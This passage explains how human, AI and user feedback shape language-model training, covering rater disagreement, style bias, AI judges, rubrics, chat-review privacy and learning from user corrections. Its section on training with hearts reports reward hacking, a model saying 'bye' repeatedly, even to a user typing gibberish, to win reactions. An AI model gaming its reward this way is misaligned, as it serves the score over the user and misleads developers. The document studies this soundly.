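Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers by AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar professional training and used the same instructions and written scoring criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage.

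Interviews showed that the three raters' disagreements reflected different priorities, not simply carelessness. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. If one rater gives 5 to an answer that immediately directs the user to emergency services, and another gives it 1 for ending the conversation, the average of 3 represents neither opinion.

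Comparisons have the same problem. If half of the reviewers prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, the reward model's loss is lowest when it gives both the same score, even though every reviewer thinks one is better.

Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much experts typically disagree, and rating a single message is unlike treating a patient. But the study shows that hiring professionals and giving them a common rubric does not ensure agreement.

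Conflicting judgments can also lead a reward model to learn superficial features such as formatting. Researchers saw this tendency in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) when they mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences. Stating what each annotator had been looking for helped to prevent it.

Some judgments may not express a preference. A reviewer who has to choose between two greetings, for example, will pick one because the form requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends leaving such exchanges out, or asking only whether the answer is acceptable. It also advises against vague criteria such as "helpful", since two people who want the same thing may understand the word differently.

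### Length and style

People often prefer longer answers with more formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It estimates how each feature of an answer is related to winning, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer.

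An answer with more bold text than its rival, by a typical margin (one standard deviation), had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 53% in an otherwise even contest. The association was slightly weaker for length and stronger for varied vocabulary, at 17%. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

The votes may still be right, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold text can help a reader find the main point. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with outside tests and found no evidence that it measured ability better than the original.

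Researchers also disagree about which feature matters most. *WorldPM* (2025) identifies length as the main stylistic influence in preference data, ahead of formatting. In the 795 votes behind *RSI Arena* (2026), lists and bold text were more strongly associated with voters' choices than length was, once the researchers considered all three together. The mix of requests and models probably affects the result.

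A small preference matters more in training than in a single vote, because reinforcement learning repeatedly favours whatever raises the score. It may also take the preference further than people would. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that people favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large. A reward model that had learned only that longer is better would keep rewarding length past that point. If Dana needed a letter telling her landlord one date, she could end up with two pages and headings.

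### Answers the reviewer can't check

A reviewer who knows nothing about tenancy law can see that Dana's first draft ignores the June date, because the date is in her landlord's letter. But if one draft put the legally required notice at three months and another at two, the reviewer would have to look it up. Someone in a hurry may choose the draft that sounds more confident, and a reward model trained on many such choices would learn to give higher scores to confident-sounding answers.

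OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip requests that required expertise they didn't have. This kept some bad judgments out of the data, but also left the model with less guidance on questions where users may be unable to spot a mistake.

Companies can hire experts instead, but this is expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, people from the relevant occupations compared documents and other work products without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors did on much easier material. As models take on longer and more specialised work, fewer people can judge the results and each judgment costs more.

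### AI judges

A developer can ask another language model to rate or rank answers. Training on such judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, an influential version that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and the developer trains on its choices as if people had made them. The reward model and its formula can stay the same as with human comparisons.

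Software can judge a chat like Dana's without any person reading it. But because software is so much cheaper than human reviewers, a company can afford to use far more chats.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human feedback, which people often describe as "high-noise, low-bias", with AI feedback, which is low-noise and high-bias. Ten tired reviewers make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out. An AI judge that overvalues citations will do so in every comparison. "Low-bias" understates human bias, though, since whole groups of people prefer long answers and bold text.

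AI judges also have biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists several, including a preference for answers that cite authorities, sound certain or contain specific numbers, whether or not the answers are correct. *Cheems* found that GPT-4o tended to prefer the answer it saw second, while the study's human annotators showed no significant preference for either position. AI judges also favour their own text, according to earlier research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). A developer can deal with order bias by showing the answers in both orders or scoring each one separately. Self-preference is harder to remove, particularly if the judge and the assistant are versions of the same model.

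### Written rubrics

Instead of asking a judge which answer is better, a developer can write a list of criteria and ask which of them each answer meets. In the method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes, each request has its own criteria, each criterion has a weight, and the weighted result becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. A rubric for Dana's letter might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | First draft | Reviewer's rewrite |
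|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the fixed term ends in June | 5 | No | Yes |
| Does not accept the increase before then | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is polite | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Invents no legal rules | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Total out of 10 | | 2 | 10 |

The rubric shows why the first draft did badly, which a single overall score doesn't. It also lists the weight of each criterion, so a developer who finds that politeness counts for too little can change one number. When a question has a known solution, the rubric has only one criterion, and software checks it.

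Developers mainly want rubrics for tasks that can't be checked automatically. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that uses rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with definite answers. Rubrics can also help when there is a definite answer, for example by penalising a maths solution that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning.

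The rubric then becomes the weak point. If it omits the June date, a charming letter that gives away Dana's rights will score full marks. Models can write rubrics, but not always good ones. In a test reported in *C2* (2026), a judge was correct 55.0% of the time without a rubric and 52.8% with rubrics it had written itself. Training the judge on both helpful and misleading rubrics improved its accuracy. With that training, one small model matched the accuracy it reached with rubrics from a model four times its size.

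### Where AI judges match people

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites an early study in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. AI judges also do well with detailed criteria. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and an AI judge applied the same rubrics to answers from six models. The judge agreed with the experts on 79% of the individual criteria. Corrected for chance, the agreement score was 0.59, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

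Professional work is harder to grade. OpenAI's automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. That gap is small, and the grader doesn't need an hour per comparison, but both figures show a lot of disagreement.

How closely AI judges agree with people depends as much on the criterion as on the subject. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the scores that five AI judges and three people gave the same answers to questions about culture. On how well an answer did its task, the judges agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective criteria, the figures were only 58% and 66%.

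AI judges appear most reliable when they compare models rather than individual answers. In *RSI Arena*, two tests that rely on AI judges ranked ten models in nearly the same order as human voters did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). Errors on single answers partly cancel out in a model's average. Such rankings may be good enough for a developer deciding which of two versions to release, but reinforcement learning depends on the score of each answer.

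Even figures like these can overstate how well an AI judge matches people. Researchers often combine several people's labels into one and compare the judge with the result. If three people prefer A and two prefer B, the combined label is A, so a judge that picks A is scored as fully correct and the two people who chose B count as wrong. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of computer-written descriptions of code, found that this practice often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people on material where the people disagree.

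Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. For *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), researchers ran five judges from three providers almost 130,000 times in total. They had a model clarify the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. A company that looked only at agreement among the judges would have thought its rubric had improved.

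### What people still do

People are still needed to find such errors, because a second AI judge may make the same mistakes as the first. A developer can have software judge most answers and people judge only a sample, which shows where the software goes wrong. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recent work on combining many cheap but biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

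People also write rubrics and the principles behind them, and they judge the tasks where AI feedback is weakest. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* cites findings that AI feedback alone made models less harmful but sometimes less correct, which is a reason to mix it with human feedback. Google and Anthropic still had people judging answers in the second half of 2026, but neither says what share of its training judgments people make.

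Human and AI judgments are not always separate. For Seed1.5-VL, reward models ranked the answers first, and annotators worked from that ranking. This saves time, but annotators may be inclined to accept the order they are shown. If the reward model had ranked Dana's first draft highest because it was polite, a hurried annotator might have left it there, and the next reward model would have learned the same mistake from a human label.

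## The people who review, and the chats they see

The annotator who overlooks the June date could be reading Dana's own letter or one that a colleague invented. Companies and journalists often use "human reviewers" for both kinds of annotator and for the people who check flagged chats. These reviewers do different work, and some never see anything a user wrote.

### Three jobs with one name

Quality reviewers read samples of real chats and judge how well the assistant did. They may be the provider's own employees, but many work for other firms. Google uses "trained service providers" for some of its reviewing. Meta has hired contractors through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier, as Smith reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025). If a provider sampled Dana's rent conversation, a quality reviewer would read it.

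Trainers write requests and good answers to them, or grade a model's answers to made-up requests. OpenAI's contractors wrote most of the requests used for InstructGPT's demonstrations. This work doesn't have to involve users' chats, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists users and "human trainers" as separate sources of data. Trainers, too, often find the work through platforms. One platform, Outlier, approached Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, in December 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025).

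Safety reviewers check users' chats that may break the rules, usually after software has flagged them. The company must be able to link each chat to an account in case it decides to close that account. Anthropic gives this work to designated members of its Trust & Safety team, while OpenAI allows both staff and service providers to investigate abuse. Microsoft also has outside research organisations look at Copilot conversations, for example to learn how people ask for extremist content.

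A job title doesn't always reveal whose words a worker sees. xAI calls Grok's annotators AI tutors, and X, the social network that offers the assistant, describes them as human reviewers who curate training data. Their work can also involve material from users. According to BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, tutors on a project that began in November 2024 looked at eight AI-generated images for each prompt and picked at least two, and the company told them that the images came from users' queries on X.

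### What the providers say about access

OpenAI gives four reasons for which authorised staff and service providers may open a user's chats:

- investigating abuse or a security incident;
- helping a user who has asked for support, or fixing a fault;
- handling a legal matter;
- improving its models, unless the user has opted out.

Opting out therefore removes only the last of these reasons. OpenAI logs all access to users' content and requires authorised staff to take security and privacy training first. It may also send "select portions" of content to outside firms for annotation and safety work.

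Anthropic gives two slightly different accounts of who can see chats. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, it says that a small number of people involved in model training can see the chats of users who allow training. On another help page, it tells consumers that its employees can't access conversations by default, with exceptions only for feedback and for enforcing its rules. The second account is accurate for users who have turned training off, but for everyone else it leaves out the people who train models, perhaps because Anthropic wrote it while it still asked for permission first, before August 2025.

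Microsoft tells Copilot users that they can't opt out of human review because people have to investigate suspected violations of its rules. That is a good reason to keep safety reviewers, but Microsoft's "trained AI experts" also read chats to make Copilot more accurate, and the company doesn't say whether turning off training stops that.

Meta has disclosed since *Privacy Matters* (2023) that people as well as software review chats with its AI. According to Meta (2025), reviewers hear recordings of voice conversations on its Quest headsets only if the user lets Meta store them, and Meta changes the pitch of the voice. Meta stores transcripts by default, for up to a year. xAI (2025) tells Grok users only that "a limited number" of authorised personnel may review their conversations, for purposes that include improving its models.

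The table compares the rules for personal accounts.

| Provider | Who may read chats | Separation from the account | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own reviewers and trained service providers | Disconnects chats before sending them to service providers | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Authorised staff and service providers | Not stated for review | Undated help page |
| Anthropic | A few people who work on model training; designated safety staff | Removes the link to the user's ID before review for training | Undated help pages |
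| Microsoft | "Trained AI experts"; outside research organisations | Removes identifying details before training; not stated for review | Undated help page |
| Meta | Trained reviewers, including contractors | Limits the personal information contractors see, with an exception for some projects | August and October 2025 |
| xAI | Authorised personnel | Not stated for review | May 2025 |

OpenAI and Microsoft both promise to reduce personal information before they train a model. A quality reviewer may read the chat before then, while the company is still deciding what to put into the dataset.

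### Google's three-year rule

Google keeps a reviewed Gemini chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Suppose Dana has set her Gemini activity to auto-delete after three months, and a reviewer reads her rent conversation in the second month. Her own copy is deleted on schedule, but Google may still keep the reviewed copy. Google disconnects that copy from Dana's account to protect her privacy from the reviewer, which also means she can no longer control it.

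### What contractors saw at Meta

Reviewers heard private material long before chat assistants became popular. Smith recalls reports from 2019 that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive Siri recordings, and that Amazon had thousands of people transcribing Alexa clips. Microsoft contractors heard children whose Xbox consoles had switched on the microphone by accident.

In August 2025, four contract workers who had reviewed chats with Meta's AI told Business Insider that users gave their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some wrote as if to a friend or a romantic partner. Two of the four had seen selfies that users sent to the chatbot, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other technology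 companies.

The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* reports that Meta itself sometimes supplied a user's name, location and hobbies so that the AI could give more personal answers. In one case, a journalist traced a user's profile within minutes.

Meta replied that it intentionally limits what personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle any they come across. It added that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information, in line with its published policies, which confirms the most surprising part of the report. Meta disputed only the impression that this access was uncontrolled.

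The AI assistant in Meta's smart glasses records audio and video, some of which is labelled by workers at a contractor called Sama. In a 2026 case, these workers reported seeing banking information, people naked in bathrooms and intimate encounters, according to *The same firm that helped train ChatGPT*, an article reposted on a web forum. Meta says that its terms explain the practice and that users have to give permission before the AI mode starts. This account is second-hand, but it points to a problem that typed chats share. The person wearing the glasses can't give permission for the other people they record, just as Dana can't agree to a review on her landlord's behalf.

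### What tutors heard at xAI

In September 2025, twelve current and former xAI workers described their work to Business Insider. They regularly came across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated images of child abuse, as Tangermann reported in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. Some felt they were eavesdropping on people who "clearly didn't understand that there's people on the other end". Workers on an assignment called Project Rabbit had to transcribe users' chats, many of them explicit, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*.

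A Washington Post investigation in early 2026 supports these accounts. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that xAI sent its human data team a waiver in spring 2025, in which it warned them that the work would involve disturbing content that might traumatise them. In the following months, the team heard sexual conversations between users and Grok, including some that took place in users' Teslas. xAI and its founder Elon Musk did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

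These workers' central claim, that people at xAI listened to users' intimate conversations, is credible because The Post obtained a copy of the waiver and xAI's rules allow its personnel to read chats to improve its models. However, it is unknown how often this happened. Most of the workers spoke anonymously, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist.

### The Gemini raters at GlobalLogic

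GlobalLogic is one of several firms that supply Google with raters, who evaluate answers from Gemini and other AI products. Google doesn't publish how many raters it uses. The Nation (2025) quotes a rough estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, but it comes from one side of a labour dispute, a woman who had been working with the raters. It is also unclear how many of these workers read users' chats and how many work on prompts written for evaluation.

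The raters complain mostly about their jobs. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who led a team, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions in early 2025. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on using its online social spaces, according to Fortune (2025). Levario continued to use the forums and lost his job. He says this happened within days of his filing a whistleblower complaint. Two other workers have complained to the US National Labor Relations Board that GlobalLogic dismissed them unfairly.

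Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employ the raters and are responsible for their working conditions, according to HR Grapevine (2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google may be right about employment law, but its answer is less satisfying to users, because Google chooses which chats to send out, and raters who are afraid to speak up at work may also hesitate to report a privacy problem.

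### How instructions shape a judgment

A rater's score reflects the company's instructions as well as the rater's opinion. According to *Grok AI*, a post in the personal newsletter The Pratt Perspective that cites leaked documents, xAI's guidelines told tutors to look out for "woke ideology". Two tutors with different politics might mark down the same answer because of that instruction, and the reward model would learn the company's view from both scores.

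Rules about what reviewers should skip also affect what a model learns. xAI originally advised several teams to skip sexual material, so as not to teach Grok to produce it. By summer 2025 that had changed, and one worker on image generation learned that labelling AI-made nude images was now acceptable. Those labels could help Grok make more convincing nude images.

Google also changed its rule on skipping tasks in December 2024. GlobalLogic's raters had been able to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths. Under the new rule, they were not to skip such prompts but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", Android Authority reported, citing documents seen by TechCrunch. They also had to note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required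 a special consent form, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass hard questions to someone better qualified. A rater with no medical training can tell whether advice about a drug is clear, but not whether the dose is right. The new rule has some merit, since most people who ask about a drug aren't doctors either, and clarity matters to them. This argument holds only if Google reads the notes and doesn't treat a high score for clarity as a score for accuracy.

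Google responded that contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. If it uses them only to measure Gemini's performance, a wrong rating makes the measurement less accurate, but the model isn't trained on it. Google does use reviewers' suggested answers to improve its models, so a bad suggestion could do more harm than a bad rating.

GlobalLogic's raters described timers of about five minutes per task, according to Particle News's summary of a WIRED investigation. In the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators needed about seven minutes just to choose between two long answers. The tasks may not be comparable, but five minutes is little time to read Dana's request, her landlord's letter and a draft reply, and check the dates.

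Companies can check the work by giving two people the same task, or by slipping in tasks with a known answer. This catches raters who click at random, but it can also penalize a careful one. If the person who prepared the known answer overlooked the June date, a rater who noticed it would appear to have made the mistake.

### From general raters to specialists

In 2023, contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. They worked for Appen and Accenture, two large outsourcing firms. That year, Google began building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, including writers and teachers, Goreja reported in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (2025).

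By 2025, GlobalLogic's direct employees earned about $28 to $32 an hour, and workers hired through other agencies earned $18 to $22. At five minutes a task, that works out to roughly $2.30 to $2.70 per judgment for direct employees and $1.50 to $1.80 for agency workers. Pay had risen since 2023, but the figures for the two years cover different employers and jobs, so they don't show how much of the rise was for expertise. The roughly $10 gap between the two groups at GlobalLogic suggests that the type of contract also affects pay.

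xAI made the change more abruptly. In September 2025 it cut more than 500 generalist tutors from a team of about 1,500, according to The Pratt Perspective, which also describes tests for tutors in science, coding, finance and medicine. A company gets more from one accountant who can spot a tax error than from several people who can't.

Higher pay has not made the work secure. GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 raters by September 2025, and WIRED saw internal documents that pointed to plans to automate the rating using data from the raters. With the move to specialists, fewer people may read users' chats, but a doctor who reviews a conversation about a rare illness will understand far more of it than a general rater would.

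### Whether removing the account name makes review anonymous

Removing the account name stops a curious reviewer from using it to look up Dana's other chats, and it means that someone who steals a batch of reviewed conversations doesn't also get a list of accounts. But her landlord's letter has her name and address at the top, and unless software finds and removes them, the reviewer knows who she is.

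Meta's contractors often had this kind of information, sometimes because Meta had provided it. Meta may be an extreme case, since the same workers saw less personal data on other companies' projects. Anthropic uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but such tools would have to remove many things besides the account name.

Less obvious details can identify someone when combined. Google reduces a user's location to a general area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before saving it with their activity. That protects someone who only asks for a pancake recipe, but if Dana mentions that she teaches the cello and lives above a bakery, a neighbour could probably pick her out from 1,000 people. Google does not specify whether reviewers see the location, but Dana's messages may reveal it.

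Safety review can't be fully anonymous, because the company has to know which account to warn or close. Google's phrase "disconnected from your account" accurately describes what happens to a chat before it goes to an outside reviewer. But none of these companies can guarantee anonymity for a chat in which the user has described her own life, because those details could identify her.

### Whether automated review would be better for privacy

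Many people would rather have software read their chats than a stranger. A human reviewer could gossip, recognise a neighbour or keep a selfie. Using software also spares workers from material like the recordings at xAI. If a provider replaced its quality reviewers with an AI judge and changed nothing else, users would probably be better off.

A provider will probably make other changes too. People can read only a tiny share of the chats with an assistant like Meta's, which had a billion monthly users in May 2025 by the company's count, but software can process all of them. It could score every conversation for quality, mood or risk, and the provider could keep the scores after deleting the text, as Anthropic does with its safety scores.

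More automated reading can lead to more human reading. Suppose a company has people read a random 1,000 out of every million chats, then adds software that scans all million and sends people the 5,945 it flags as suspicious, as in the earlier example. People now read almost six times as many chats, and the flagged ones are likely to be more sensitive than a random sample. Even if the software didn't send chats to people, they would probably still read some to check its judgments.

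How much privacy users gain depends on what the software stores and who sees its results. Microsoft says it monitors its business assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, for abuse in real time, without standing access to customers' data for either human or automated review. Software that checks each message as it arrives and keeps nothing is better for privacy than a human reviewer with a three-year archive. But it may well be worse if it scans everything, stores its scores and forwards the most intimate chats to a contractor.

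## Thumbs, corrections and other feedback from users

Users judge an assistant's answers too, without pay or instructions. They give explicit feedback through dedicated controls, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a form for reporting a harmful answer, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback is any other behaviour that may reveal what a user thought of an answer. Dana didn't press a button when the first draft accepted the rent increase, but she pointed out the June date and then copied the second draft. Other users rephrase a request, complain, ask the same thing again or leave.

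### Why implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous

Most users don't press feedback buttons. Meta's assistant lets them put a heart on an answer, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. Follow-up messages are far more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the messages people sent in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

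| Kind of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

More than a quarter of the messages contained some hint of what was wrong or missing, and the share rose to 83% after the fifth turn. WildChat's users used older models, so people probably correct today's assistants less often.

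Users' messages can be hard to interpret. "Make it shorter" may be a complaint that a letter is too long, or just the next request after a good draft. Someone who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to individual users, therefore assumes only that users who give feedback are, on average, trying to get an answer they will like more. But in any one conversation, the user may have changed goals or the model may have misunderstood the feedback.

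Software also misses much of the feedback in users' messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, hand-labelled the follow-ups in about 100 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback. A current model would probably do better, but a company that trains on millions of chats has to rely on software for this labelling.

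Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that correction could produce a model that gives everyone vegan pasta recipes. They had a model judge whether each complaint would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. Dana's correction would pass this test because the June date was in the letter she had uploaded.

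### What pressing a button hands over

If Dana has opted out of training, the opt-out presumably covers a correction she types, like anything else she types. But if she presses thumbs-down, the opt-out no longer protects the conversation. The table shows what each provider may then do with a conversation from a personal account.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, with Keep activity off |
|---|---|---|---|
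| What it takes | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, including content, custom styles and preferences | The feedback, the last 24 hours of chats, and any uploads and connected-app data in them |
| Training | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human review | Not stated in the feedback rule | Not stated in the feedback rule | Yes, by specially trained teams |
| Retention period | No separate period stated | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years once reviewed |
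| Link to the user | Not stated in the feedback rule | Removed before Anthropic uses the feedback | Removed from reviewed feedback |

OpenAI mentions thumbs ratings only as an example of feedback, so choosing between two answers may have the same effect as a rating. Anthropic leaves raw content from connected services out of feedback too, and promises not to combine feedback with the user's other conversations. It may use the feedback for training, for research and to study user behaviour. Anthropic also keeps feedback from business accounts for up to five years.

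Google collects the most data with feedback. If Dana asks Gemini about a rash in the morning and presses thumbs-down on the rent letter in a separate chat that afternoon, Google may also collect the morning chat as context for her feedback. Google says people must read feedback to identify and deal with the problems it raises, and that the law sometimes requires this. That is a fair reason to read the rent letter, but a weaker reason to collect an unrelated chat about her health.

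With ChatGPT or Claude, users can limit what they share when rating an answer by asking the question again in a new chat, without the private details, and rating the answer there. This works with Gemini only if they also wait a day.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta tested whether users' reactions could improve a model. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They raised the share of answers with hearts in this data to 10% so that the reward model had enough examples. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts from real users.

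The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. Training for all three also used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
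|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise is an increase from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million answers. For the moderate version, the plausible gain was about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. In tests, both versions trained on hearts also broke safety rules in nearly 13% of cases, slightly more than the baseline's 11.4%.

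The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In some conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

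The experiment shows that a company can get more hearts by training for them, but it is weaker evidence that the assistant improved. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, but people who already like an assistant would tend both to give more hearts and to keep using it.

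*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of such signals at Meta, in work to improve the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tried to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. These signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The researchers relied mainly on rankings by trained annotators, and in the end used only two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuing the chat, to help select training examples.

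Seven of the eight versions they released to the public increased both the number of people using the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much they used them, by up to 19.4%. Since most of the reward came from annotators, the experiment doesn't show how much the users' signals contributed. It does show that the meaning of a signal depends on the product. Another message to an AI character may mean that the user is enjoying the chat, but Dana's second message meant that her draft was wrong.

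### Learning from what users type next

A correction carries more information than a heart because the user can say what to change. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps in training. They took 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models to imitate the new answers. The table gives the results for WildChat on two tests: MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer, harder requests from real users.

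| Model and test | Before training | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, short questions | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, short questions | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, harder requests | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, harder requests | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the harder requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests already contained clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. With conversations from LMSYS, the complaints made little difference even on the short questions.

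Jin and colleagues, also working with Meta, got better results from WildChat. They had a small Llama model revise each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. They also gave it a short description of each user's tastes, based on that user's earlier chats. An AI judge imitating the user preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the untrained model. Ten people who compared answers from the trained and untrained models chose the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

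Much of that gain didn't depend on the complaints. A copy trained on answers rewritten from scratch, without the feedback, reached 46.3% with the same AI judge. On a standard test not tied to particular users, the scores were almost the same, at 35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without. The feedback seems to have helped mainly with tailoring answers to each user.

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment on mathematics and science, in which simulated users pointed out a faulty step in a maths solution without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy across four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. A complaint can thus be useful even if the user doesn't know the right answer, provided the mistake is real.

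In 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do without rewritten answers and a reward model. Their method compares how likely the model finds each token of an answer before and after it sees the user's reply:

Aᵢ = ln( P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / P(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, x is the conversation up to that answer, and o is the user's next message. P is the probability the model assigns to the token given the tokens before it. Training makes the token more likely in future if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

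Suppose the model gives the word "accept" in Dana's first draft a probability of 40%. With her message about June added to the input, the probability falls to 2%. The ratio is 0.05 and its logarithm is about −3, so training strongly pushes down the probability of "accept" at that point. "Dear" at the top of the letter is as likely as before, so its logarithm is 0 and training leaves it unchanged. If Dana had moved on to another subject, few probabilities would change, which is why irrelevant replies do little harm.

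The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 ordinary WildChat conversations that nobody had labelled. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, mostly by one to three percentage points. A smaller version rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on a test of general helpfulness but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies underrated feedback because they used AI judges. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint, and checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, seeing the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong AI judge chose it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

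This may explain part of the disappointing result in Liu and colleagues' experiment, since GPT-4 graded both of its tests. But the check on the real conversations was unreliable. The researchers used software to judge whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, and its ratings agreed only weakly with a person's (0.24, corrected for chance). The ratings also favoured the model that had seen the complaint, even if the user was mistaken. The results on 2,000 answers with deliberately inserted errors are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong. The larger model fixed 95.6% of these with feedback and 86.3% without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions but didn't measure how much a model would learn from training on them.

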